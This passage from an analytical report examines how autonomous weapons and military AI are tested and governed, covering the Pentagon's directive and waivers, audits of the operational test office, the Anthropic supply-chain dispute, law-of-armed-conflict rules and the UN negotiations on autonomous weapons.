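| Review before development | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | Test plans of "a sufficient standard" | The number of trials and the confidence level |
| Developmental and operational tests | The service, with the test office for programmes it oversees | AI robust "according to design requirements" | A pass mark for each task and condition |
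| Review before fielding | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | Failures reduced to "acceptable levels" | The acceptable rate of wrong strikes |
| Changes after fielding | The service and the test office | "Appropriate" new testing | Which changes need which tests |
| Waiver | The deputy secretary | "Urgent military need" | What counts as urgent, and for how long |

The directive could not reasonably set one error threshold for every weapon, because it covers missile interceptors as well as drones. A false positive rate of 0.04 per cent might suit one but make no sense for the other. The directive also doesn't require each programme to state its own acceptable rate of wrong strikes and defend it before testing starts, which is a more serious gap. It lists minimum thresholds among the Pentagon's research priorities, next to new test methods, which suggests that officials regarded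 them as unfinished work. It asks for "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI parts of a weapon, but for the AI it uses that phrase only about putting the department's ethical principles into practice.

### Exemptions and waivers

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and three groups of autonomous weapons from senior review. The first group protects staffed bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, and the second protects uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. An operator must supervise the weapons in both groups, which may select only equipment, not people, as targets. The third group uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would presumably include jamming it.

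The defensive exemptions make sense where missiles arrive too quickly for a committee to deliberate, and the exempt weapons still need testing. But limiting their targets to equipment protects people less than it seems to, because a crewed aircraft is also equipment. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was performing roughly the kind of defense that the exemption describes.

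In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver covers the two approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the separate testing requirement, so a service that obtained one for the drone would still have to test it. However, no top Pentagon official would have to verify that it had done so. The waiver clause also sets no expiry date, so an emergency approval could in principle last as long as the weapon.

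Outsiders can't see how often any of this happens. A working group advises the reviewers and can tell a service whether its weapon needs review, but all the group's members are federal employees or serving military personnel. When journalists asked about specific weapons, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular system (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

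### The rules in force in December 2026

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. As far as public sources show, the Pentagon had not published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. This is uncertain because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and the memorandum also orders a classified annex.

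The memorandum favours faster adoption but also asks for more testing. It gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and it calls for an AI test range if Congress funds it. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A stress test measures something close to this, but the memorandum does not specify what level of performance is required.

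Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum to object to the 90-day deadline. He worried that a hasty update would compress testing and lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He also argued that American forces depend on other countries for bases and permission to fly through their airspace, which a government might withdraw after an autonomous weapon killed its citizens. An enemy therefore has a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into attacking the wrong people, and stress tests have to include opponents who try to do this. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk, and how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or by recommendations from decision-support software.

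A defence secretary can replace a directive, but only Congress can change a statute. Congress has so far legislated more about the people who test weapons than about how well the weapons must perform. Section 904 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the operational test office to carry out its legal duties.

The Senate's draft of the 2027 act would go further by writing the directive's review process into law and requiring systems to let operators supervise and stop them, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Systems would also have to record the data and logic behind each target selection. A central repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could help with the shortage of ground truth after strikes, because a near miss leaves investigators with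 witnesses to interview and equipment to examine. The draft would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The House version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own directive to account for many of the same issues. According to Liang, neither draft includes an error rate. In mid-November, Congress had yet to negotiate and pass a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats were about to take control of both chambers, which made the outcome harder to predict.

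### Cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the operational test office in 1983 after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, failed its tests. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, which makes the office more independent than a programme's own testers. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. In his memorandum, he promised savings of more than $300 million a year.

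GAO, the congressional audit office, published its review of the changes on 30 June 2026. The testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) that cites the audit. The number of programmes per civilian post therefore rose from about 2.1 to about 5.8, which is only a rough measure of workload because the posts include administrators and exclude military staff. GAO found that some employees had to oversee types of weapon they knew little about. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped.

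The test office's oversight is thinnest on the Pentagon's "middle tier", an acquisition route for rapid prototyping and fielding. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 efforts on this route, or about 14 per cent. Members of its staff told the auditors that the armed services could use the route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. The directive still requires testing of autonomous weapons on every route, but the office reviews and approves test plans only for major programmes and those on its list. For the other 95 or so efforts, the service that wants the weapon largely judges its own tests.

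Much of the evidence about the effects of the cuts comes from employees whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, though they are also best placed to know what they no longer have time to check. GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. Its letter to Congress refers to several factors behind the shorter oversight list, so the cuts may not be the only cause. The audit covers every kind of weapon and does not single out AI. The main harm staff described is a greater risk that weapons reach troops with undocumented faults. This risk is hard to measure because a weapon's records look the same whether it has undocumented faults or none.

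For AI, the cuts matter most after a weapon is fielded. The directive makes the test office responsible for ordering data collection and deciding which new or altered operating states need more testing. A conventional missile may need such a decision every few years, whereas engineers might retrain the drone's model every month. If ten AI weapons on the office's list were each updated monthly, its staff would have to decide 120 times a year whether to retest.

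The public also has less information than before, because all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. Members of both armed services committees asked Hegseth to restore them. The members noted that, as of May, the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation. The 2026 act's instruction to fund the office properly seems to have had little effect so far. According to Liang, the Pentagon's next budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. As of June, the office was analysing its own staffing and workload in response to questions from Congress.

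### The audit of ten AI projects

A second GAO audit, published on 14 October 2026, focused on AI. The auditors surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different weapon or tool, including systems that identify targets automatically. The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects under way. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story from the broadcaster NPR carried by KJZZ, describes the results. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operational conditions. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after fielding.

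Ten projects are too few to support a claim about the other 290. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 7 to 65 per cent. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, when an official may not know what will happen in three years. A "don't know" is more worrying for a project close to fielding. If the project is an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, the directive requires a monitoring regime to be in place before the three officials approve it.

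The principles come from a 2021 memorandum. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, distinguished it from a binding department instruction. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. The division that helps programmes follow them had permission in 2023 to hire ten people, but by February 2026 it had hired only three, and the auditors considered further hiring unlikely. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the understaffing and clarify who does what, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

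### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth argues that slow approval is itself dangerous. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced in a memorandum that it would become an "AI-first" force across all its components. In a speech the same month, Hegseth said it was unacceptable for staffing and committee cycles to take months or years, and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". By alignment he presumably meant how closely a model's behaviour matches what its users intend. His argument applies the earlier point about delay to the whole department, since an army that is still testing an excellent system may lose to an enemy that fields an adequate one this year.

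His most detailed attempt to act on this concerns defences against drones. The case for speed is unusually good here because small drones already threaten bases, and a unit without a working defence can't wait for a perfect one. *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, from ExecutiveGov, describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 in which he tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of getting the information they need, and if an approving official doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must tell Hegseth's front office. When tests suggest low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals while the remaining paperwork continues.

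The memorandum also bars a service from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a "material change" creates new risk, and it requires that commanders facing the same threat be able to rely on other services' test results. This could save time without reducing safety. If four services each ran a test of 299 trials, they would carry out 1,196 trials when 299 might be enough. But sharing results works only if the conditions are the same. A jammer that passed its tests in an empty desert may cause problems near a civilian airport, and an official with a 30-day deadline may be tempted to treat the two places as one use case.

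The memorandum sets a deadline for approvals but, according to ExecutiveGov, no limit on how often an approved system may hit the wrong aircraft. Because officials must explain missed deadlines but have no maximum failure rate to enforce when they approve a doubtful system, they have an incentive to approve, whatever Hegseth intended. A written acceptance threshold would balance that incentive. For example, an interim approval might last 60 days and end early if the system made more than two wrong engagements.

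Supporters of speed outside government make a somewhat different case. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that indefinite caution is not neutral, because Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from each engagement. The paper's own evidence for this is weaker, since it also finds that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish aboard a drone, and that Russia has only come closest, with its V2U. But CSIS's recommendation doesn't depend on Russia's exact lead. It wants the American military to experiment with autonomy in its own exercises now and systematically evaluate where the systems fail and what risks they carry. Those exercises would produce much of the evidence needed for an acceptance threshold, and would reveal failures on a range rather than through a strike on a bus.

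GAO's 2025 audit of testing policy recommended involving testers early and testing repeatedly so that programmes could deliver sooner. A fault in how the drone performs in fog delays the programme by a few weeks if testers find it in simulation, and perhaps by a year if they find it after the factory has built 5,000 drones. According to Warren's office, the Pentagon had not addressed any of the audit's 13 recommendations by August 2026.

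### The targeting doctrine and Project Agincourt

The April 2026 targeting doctrine describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor it. It also states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", as NDTV reports. The doctrine refers to "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The passage is in a chapter on the future of targeting, so it doesn't authorise any weapon. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the Pentagon was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future.

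The change would still affect testing. If a person starts each attack, testers can measure how many of the machine's errors that person catches. If the machine starts the attack and a person only watches, testers need to know how quickly the person notices a mistake and whether the weapon can still stop. A supervisor who needs 12 seconds to intervene cannot stop a drone that is 10 seconds from its target, however accurate the software is on average.

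Project Agincourt, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, is a one-year effort to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Its leaders, the former energy trader and Marine Owen West and the Navy SEAL Max Strasiser, want the command to begin work by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that they describe its mission as rapidly building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things worth more than the drones that hit them. The deadlines she lists concern careers in robotics, talks with Congress about buying powers, and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

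A command with that mission could reasonably use combat performance to decide which drones to buy in larger numbers, because combat is harder for a manufacturer to rehearse than a demonstration. But the choice would depend heavily on what the command counts. Suppose one type of drone destroys 80 enemy vehicles and hits 2 wrong objects, while another, for the same money, destroys 120 and hits 18 wrong objects. The second would rank well ahead on vehicles destroyed and on cost per vehicle, although 13 per cent of its hits are wrong, compared with 2.4 per cent for the first. Wrong strikes are also the hardest for analysts to confirm, so the recorded difference would probably be smaller than the real one.

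Selecting weapons by their combat results also means fielding them before those results exist. This kind of selection can replace a contest between manufacturers, but not an acceptance threshold, which has to keep the worst systems out of the first battle. It would be sensible to first require every drone to meet the same limits on wrong strikes, and then to choose among those that pass by their combat results.

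### Anthropic's limit on the use of its models

A supplier can also refuse to allow uses of its product that it considers unsuitable. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models, had safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. Hegseth ordered a new policy on 9 January 2026 requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed the two safeguards. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions. It also designated the company a supply chain risk.

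The weapons safeguard works like a limit on operating conditions set by the supplier instead of the buyer, as when an aircraft engine maker refuses to certify an engine above a certain temperature. The developer of a large language model knows a good deal about how it fails, but has a commercial reason to hide its weaknesses. A supplier that gives up sales to restrict a use is therefore somewhat more believable than one that promises the model can do anything.

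A supplier's refusal is a crude form of oversight, though. It specifies no error rate, task or conditions, so no test result could show that a later model had become good enough. It also covers only one company's models, and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor with fewer scruples and possibly a worse model. Companies like Anthropic don't supply the small image detectors that guide most drones.

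The government answers that elected leaders and the military chain of command should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a commander can't depend on software whose maker may withhold it. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable, or materially modify an AI system that troops rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many people see the termination rule as a response to the dispute with Anthropic, and that the memorandum places accountability within the chain of command, not with outside regulators.

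The military has good reason to worry about depending on an AI company. If a decision by the company stopped a model from working during an attack, that would be as much a failure as the model mistaking a bus for a tank. But a restriction that both sides know about when they sign the contract doesn't create that danger, because commanders can plan around it, as they do with a drone that can't fly in snow.

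A contract that permits "any lawful use" does not make the model reliable enough for every lawful use. Removing the supplier's limit leaves the Pentagon's own tests as the main protection, and the directive sets no pass mark for those tests when the weapon is fully autonomous. The supplier and the Pentagon could in principle settle part of their disagreement with measurements. The supplier would disclose the conditions in which its model fails, government testers would try the model in the proposed weapon, and the Pentagon would take formal responsibility for any use beyond what the results support.

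By late October 2026, Anthropic had asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the supply chain designation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Companies normally ask for this after losing before a smaller panel of judges.

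## Legal review and international standards

The Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons at any time, but American forces, like all others, must also obey the law of armed conflict. This law bans some weapons and restricts how armies may use the rest. It sets no acceptable error rate, so lawyers have to work out how a test result applies to each rule.

### Reviewing new weapons under Article 36

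Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its members to review new weapons. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty also applies to states that buy weapons, so a country that imported the hypothetical farmland drone, now armed with a warhead, would have to review it even if the exporting government had already done so.

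Most states, including Britain, China and Russia, have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Türkiye have not. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, points out that American policy has long required legal reviews anyway. According to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, Türkiye told UN talks in September 2026 that each state should carry out reviews in line with its own obligations. It added that joining the consensus did not mean it accepted the agreed wording as settled law for every country.

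Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the type of weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody can aim it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. They judge the weapon by its normal, expected use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier can shoot a civilian with it. Reviewers can learn most of what they need to know about a shell from its design and from data on where it lands. They can't tell what a drone that picks targets with a neural network will attack by studying its design, so they rely mainly on test results to judge whether anyone can aim it.

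Article 36 doesn't specify how many mistakes make a weapon indiscriminate. If a drone with the detector described earlier attacked everything it nominated, it would hit 49 wrong objects for every 19 tanks over farmland where tanks are rare, and it is hard to imagine a lawyer approving that. Over a road where scouts have just reported a column, it would hit 40 wrong objects for every 190 tanks. A lawyer might still refuse, but the article's phrase "in some or all circumstances" allows different conclusions about the two places. Reviewers can limit approval to the operating envelope that testers have established, and this is probably the most useful contribution test evidence can make.

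The article leaves much to each government's discretion. A state doesn't have to publish its review or let outsiders check it. Lawyers can also disagree about whether targeting software such as Maven is a "means or method of warfare", since it doesn't fire anything, though it affects how an army chooses its targets. The article also doesn't define when a retrained model becomes a new weapon. Kwik's Iterative Assessment avoids that problem by treating every legal approval as provisional.

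### Distinction

An Article 36 review covers a type of weapon, while the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to each attack. Anews notes that these rules already cover autonomous weapons, whether or not states agree on new rules.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. For a drone that looks for armoured vehicles, the false positive rate is good evidence of whether its attacks would comply with this rule, because a tank is a military objective by its nature. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then returned to civilian use before the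 strike. A detector that labelled it "bus" both times would have made no error, even though the bus's legal status had changed.

The law of war protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, so a lawful target may stop being one in the seconds it takes him to drop his rifle and raise his hands. The tests behind an overall error rate for recognising soldiers may not include any such cases. Testers could stage surrenders and measure how often the weapon holds its fire, but people surrender in many ways, often in poor light and under fire, and an enemy may fake a surrender to get close.

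The protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't define doubt as a percentage. If a system's confidence scores are calibrated, four in ten labels given 60 per cent confidence are wrong, which surely counts as doubt. At 99 per cent, reasonable commanders could disagree about whether any doubt remained, and the answer might depend on whether they had time to look again.

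Callahan believes that enough testing can provide the confidence that distinction requires. He imagines a surveillance system watching a convoy of identical pickup trucks, of a model that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. He wants testers to try thousands of similarly ambiguous scenarios beforehand. Those tests would be valuable mainly for showing when the system should decline to classify what it detects. If the trucks look identical, no amount of training on images will separate them, and the system needs other evidence, such as where the trucks came from. Callahan works for Scale AI, which sells AI systems to armed forces and evaluates models, so he has a commercial interest in this answer.

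### Proportionality and precautions

Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Tests can help estimate that harm. Suppose an armed drone hits its target vehicle in 95 per cent of attacks, and in the other 5 per cent it flies into a house beside the road and kills two civilians on average. The expected toll is 0.05 × 2, or 0.1 civilian deaths per attack.

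No test can establish whether an expected 0.1 civilian deaths per attack is excessive. A commander might accept that risk to stop a tank that is shelling a village, but refuse it for a tank that has broken down 30 kilometres from the fighting. The drone and its error rate are the same in both cases, but the military advantage is much greater in the first. Because the law applies to each attack separately, a thousand lawful attacks could still kill about 100 civilians.

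The problem is worse for large language models that recommend strikes. Callahan suggests testing in scenarios whether they propose less harmful alternatives, such as a smaller munition or a different angle of attack, and whether they recommend against a strike when the harm would be excessive. The first check is practical, but the second requires a set of correct answers, which experienced officers may not agree on.

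Testers can partly avoid this difficulty by looking for inconsistency. If a model rejects a strike with three civilians nearby and approves the same strike with six, at least one answer is wrong, whatever the correct limit is. Callahan describes related work by Scale AI and CSIS on foreign policy decisions, in which language models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China, Russia or India. Such a bias is a reason to distrust a model even if nobody knows the best policy. But a model can be consistently wrong, so passing a consistency test is only limited evidence that its answers are right.

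The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, to cancel an attack if the target turns out to be protected, and to warn civilians where circumstances permit. Measurements are more useful for applying this rule than for judging proportionality. If an army has two suitable drones available, and one attacks the wrong object once in every 50 attacks and the other once in every 500, the rule favours the second. Testers can also measure how long an operator takes to cancel an attack, and how many of the drone's mistakes a second sensor catches.

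What is feasible still depends on the circumstances. A crew that has watched a stationary vehicle for an hour can replay the video and call another unit, while a crew under fire may have ten seconds to decide. The UN mission that investigated the Minab school strike applied this rule when it faulted the United States for not doing everything feasible to verify the target. A good score in recognising buildings would not have been a defence.

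### Whether a low error rate can justify a machine's decision to kill

Human Rights Watch has long argued that a machine violates human dignity when it decides to kill someone, even a lawful target, and the ICRC has raised the same concern. A soldier can recognise a target as a human being and hold his fire for a reason nobody wrote down beforehand. An autonomous weapon compares sensor data with a target profile and attacks if they match. The only human decision is that anybody who fits the profile should die, so nobody considers the particular person who is killed.

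Suppose a court replaced its trials with a program that predicted guilt from phone records and was right more often than juries. A guilty defendant could still object that nobody had heard his case. Raising the program's accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent would reduce wrongful convictions, but it wouldn't give anyone a hearing. On this view, a better test score for a weapon is welcome because the weapon hits fewer people by mistake, but it doesn't answer the objection.

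Thresholds may even make the wrong worse. If a rule permits one wrong strike in 500, and each wrong strike hits a family, officials know that about two families will be hit in every 1,000 attacks. When a family is hit, the engineers have met the threshold and the commander has stayed within the operating limits, so everyone has followed the rules and nobody chose to kill those people, although somebody approved the error rate. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the UN talks, welcomed draft wording under which states cannot transfer responsibility to machines. It is much harder to say which person should bear responsibility for an error within the approved rate.

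The opposing argument is that banning or delaying a machine that errs less often than soldiers leads to more people being killed in mistaken strikes. The passengers on a bus would presumably prefer whichever attacker was less likely to hit them. Machines don't get frightened, exhausted or vengeful, as soldiers can. Armies also already kill without considering individuals, since an artillery crew that shells a position ten kilometres away never sees the people in it. Russia takes this side in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, where its delegate claimed, without offering figures, that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce harm under the law of armed conflict.

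Like the case against delay, this argument assumes that the comparison is fair and that the number of attacks does not increase. A fair comparison here has to count attacks on people who were surrendering. Tests and military records could in principle show whether both assumptions hold. The argument also assumes that results are what matter morally, which no measurement could establish.

The dignity argument also depends on the factual assumption that humans deciding to kill give the matter consideration that machines can't. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name, as some Israeli officers said they did and the Israeli military disputes, barely does so. Supporters can answer that a hurried officer is failing at something he could do properly, whereas a machine can't do it at all. They also have to accept that a ban might lead to more deaths if the machine is more accurate, and that keeping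 the decision human justifies those deaths.

In its working paper, the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law, including the ban on refusing to take prisoners. It also warns that police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort, and that criminals and armed groups might acquire them. It therefore proposes banning any autonomous weapon that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. It would permit autonomous weapons against equipment only if the target is military by nature, such as a tank or a warship.

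Good test results, such as evidence that a weapon reliably recognised surrender, could weaken part of this practical case but would not affect the dignity argument. The exception for tanks also fits the practical case better. A tank has a crew, and a drone that attacks it autonomously kills people whom nobody has considered individually, so a strict dignity argument would seem to forbid the attack. The exception makes sense if the main worry is that the weapon will hit someone the law protects. In practice, the two sides therefore disagree most about weapons that target people. For a drone that attacks only armoured vehicles, both would need to know its error rate.

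### The UN text on autonomous weapons

States negotiate over autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of governmental experts adopted a report with elements of a possible instrument. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2026) lists the report as the last in a series of texts that includes drafts from December 2025 and from June, July and 3 September 2026.

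The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". This definition includes the Harpy and excludes Maven, while the AI-LAWS criteria do the opposite. The draft forbids using such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. It also recommends limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks, and on the system's ability to change its own mission parameters, including by learning during the mission.

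The clause about anticipating effects gives tests their clearest legal role. If nobody has flown the drone in snow, a commander will struggle to show that he could anticipate its effects there. Testers can also check most of the recommended limits directly, such as whether the drone stops attacking after 20 minutes or attacks only inside a marked area. But the draft doesn't say how well anyone must be able to anticipate the effects, so a commander might claim to have done so whether the drone has made 20 test flights or 2,000.

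A separate list sets out what states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". It includes testing these weapons, for example by realistic simulation, and reviewing modifications that significantly affect how the system identifies, selects or engages targets. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked the group to delete "in addition to their legal obligations" because the campaign wants the whole section to become binding.

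The text changed considerably before its adoption. The chair explained the draft of 3 September in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript. He removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. He also replaced "substantially" with "material" throughout to reduce ambiguity. This is probably a small improvement, but if a "material" change triggers a retest, engineers still can't tell whether a fall in recall from 95 to 92 per cent counts.

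The December draft had also asked states to ensure that commanders and operators understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The chair said that such understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new wording requires only that the weapon "can be understood". An army could arguably meet this requirement with a thorough test report, even if no operator has read it.

Delegations also argued about the conditions for testing. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation wanted to keep the reference to realistic simulations, arguing that tests should reflect the unpredictability of combat because these systems have limits and may be biased. It accepted an ICRC suggestion to mention how representative the tests are. The July draft had already referred to "realistic and variable operational environments" and to predictable, reliable functions, both of which the ICRC considered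 essential. The ICRC also regretted that this draft did not ban targeting people and no longer restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature.

Hours before the adoption, the chair recorded how the group understood its definition. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, the definition covers a weapon for what it can do, regardless of its purpose or main function. A drone with both manual and autonomous modes is therefore covered, even if a government declares that it intends to use only the manual one. The chair also distinguished between a class of targets from which the weapon chooses and a particular formation that planners have identified. Only the class counts towards the definition. A drone sent after any tank in a district is covered, while one sent after a known column may not be, though the distinction becomes hard to apply once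 the column scatters.

In November, states agreed on a two-year mandate that allows the experts' group to recommend a binding protocol, Anews reports. Nearly 100 states wanted to adopt a binding treaty quickly, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and the convention works by consensus, so one objection is enough to block one. A month earlier, 163 states had supported negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto.

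Austria thinks more deliberation will not settle the remaining disagreements. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, its delegate complained that a few countries had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Earlier in the meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions and wanted states to choose their own methods of human control.

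### British, NATO and expert standards

Testing standards can develop faster than a treaty. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, Britain's 2024 guidance on dependable AI in defence proposes certification, third-party audits, certified operators, and a ban on delegating certain decisions to machines. They consider it stronger than the Pentagon's directive, but note that it isn't a binding regulatory framework and leaves open how to validate a model that keeps adapting.

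NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in July 2024. Callahan lists its six principles for responsible use, which include lawfulness, reliability and "governability". The revised strategy also aims to build a framework for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. The innovation programme DIANA, whose charter NATO leaders endorsed in 2022, provides a network of test centres. These centres are useful, but the reliability principle doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, such as how often a drone may mistake a bus for a tank.

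*Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, summarises a white paper by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts. They worked on it for nearly two years in a "track 2" dialogue, in which academics and former officials meet without representing their governments. Their 22 practices are the most detailed of these standards on testing. The practices include using test data from conditions as close as possible to those of deployment, testing fail-safe modes, and planning how to validate simulations when an enemy is likely to deceive the model. The summary also recommends independent red teams.

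The same practices also cover fielded systems. Before a military uses a system in a new operational context, or when its environment changes significantly, testers should identify the hazards again and deal with them. Test plans should also explain how to check whether a fielded system still meets its performance goals. If a brigade moved the farmland drone from Ukraine to a desert, testers would have to reassess its hazards before the first flight. Until states have more experience, the experts would apply the precautionary principle, under which governments proceed cautiously when they can't be sure of a technology's effects. This conflicts with Hegseth's view that moving slowly is the greater risk.

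The table compares these standards with the UN's December draft. Its British row follows Simmons-Edler and colleagues' account, and its NATO row follows Callahan's.

| Standard | Realistic tests | Numerical pass mark | Independent checks | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British guidance | Certification, but no test conditions described | None described | Audits by third parties | Unresolved for adaptive models |
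| NATO strategy | A general testing framework | None described | Test centres, but no required audit described | None described |
| CNAS practices | Yes, ideally with real-world data | Metrics recommended, but no values | Independent red teams | Yes, for new settings and significant changes |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Realistic simulations | None | None from outside the state | Review after significant modifications |

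As described, neither these standards nor the Pentagon's directive sets an acceptable error rate or requires each programme to state its own before testing begins. The CNAS practices come closest by calling for clear performance indicators.

The practices are also evidence that Chinese and American specialists can agree on how to test military AI, which is encouraging because their governments agree on little else in this area. This evidence is limited because none of the participants could make commitments on behalf of a government. The experts left the hardest matter for later, recommending only that states consider which practices could become binding and how to enforce them.

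### The proposed consortium

Simmons-Edler and colleagues would give this work to a voluntary international consortium. Participating states would agree on behavioural benchmarks, on performance thresholds for changed conditions, and on how to document failures that appear only after deployment. Each government would then test its own weapons with its own personnel. States that joined would help set the standards, which members would revise as new weapons and failures appeared. Simmons-Edler and colleagues prefer this to a treaty because treaties change too slowly for the technology. CCW members have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade, which supports this argument.

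The proposal compares the consortium to the bodies that maintain internet protocols and to systems for auditing financial risk. The internet comparison is too favorable, because a computer must follow the protocols to communicate with others, which gives its owner an immediate reason to comply, whereas a drone can fly just as well without meeting a testing standard. Bank audits are a closer match, but they work partly because regulators can punish banks. Among allies, a consortium might create a similar incentive if members refused to accept target data from any system that hadn't passed the tests.

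Simmons-Edler and colleagues also suggest that the consortium could coordinate audits and verify compliance. They don't explain how it would do this if each government tests its own weapons.

### Secrecy and self-certification

A state has good reason to hide its test results. If it published that its drone stops finding tanks when visibility drops below 1.8 kilometres, an enemy would know to move in fog. Test methods are much less sensitive, so states could share them and keep the results secret. At the September talks, Türkiye insisted that nothing in the UN report should require it to share source code, training data or proprietary technology, and sharing test methods would meet even that condition.

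Self-certification is a more serious weakness, because a government that wants a weapon can choose a favourable test without lying. Suppose the agreed threshold is 90 per cent recall, and a drone finds 97 per cent of tanks in open country and 70 per cent in woodland. The drone passes with an average of 91.6 per cent if 80 per cent of the tanks in the test are in the open, but fails with 83.5 per cent if they are split evenly between the two. A common standard therefore has to specify the mix of conditions or, better, require a pass in each.

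A government can also repeat a test until the weapon passes. If a poor weapon has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance of at least one pass in 14 attempts is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51 per cent. Anyone who sees only the report of the successful test may think the weapon is good.

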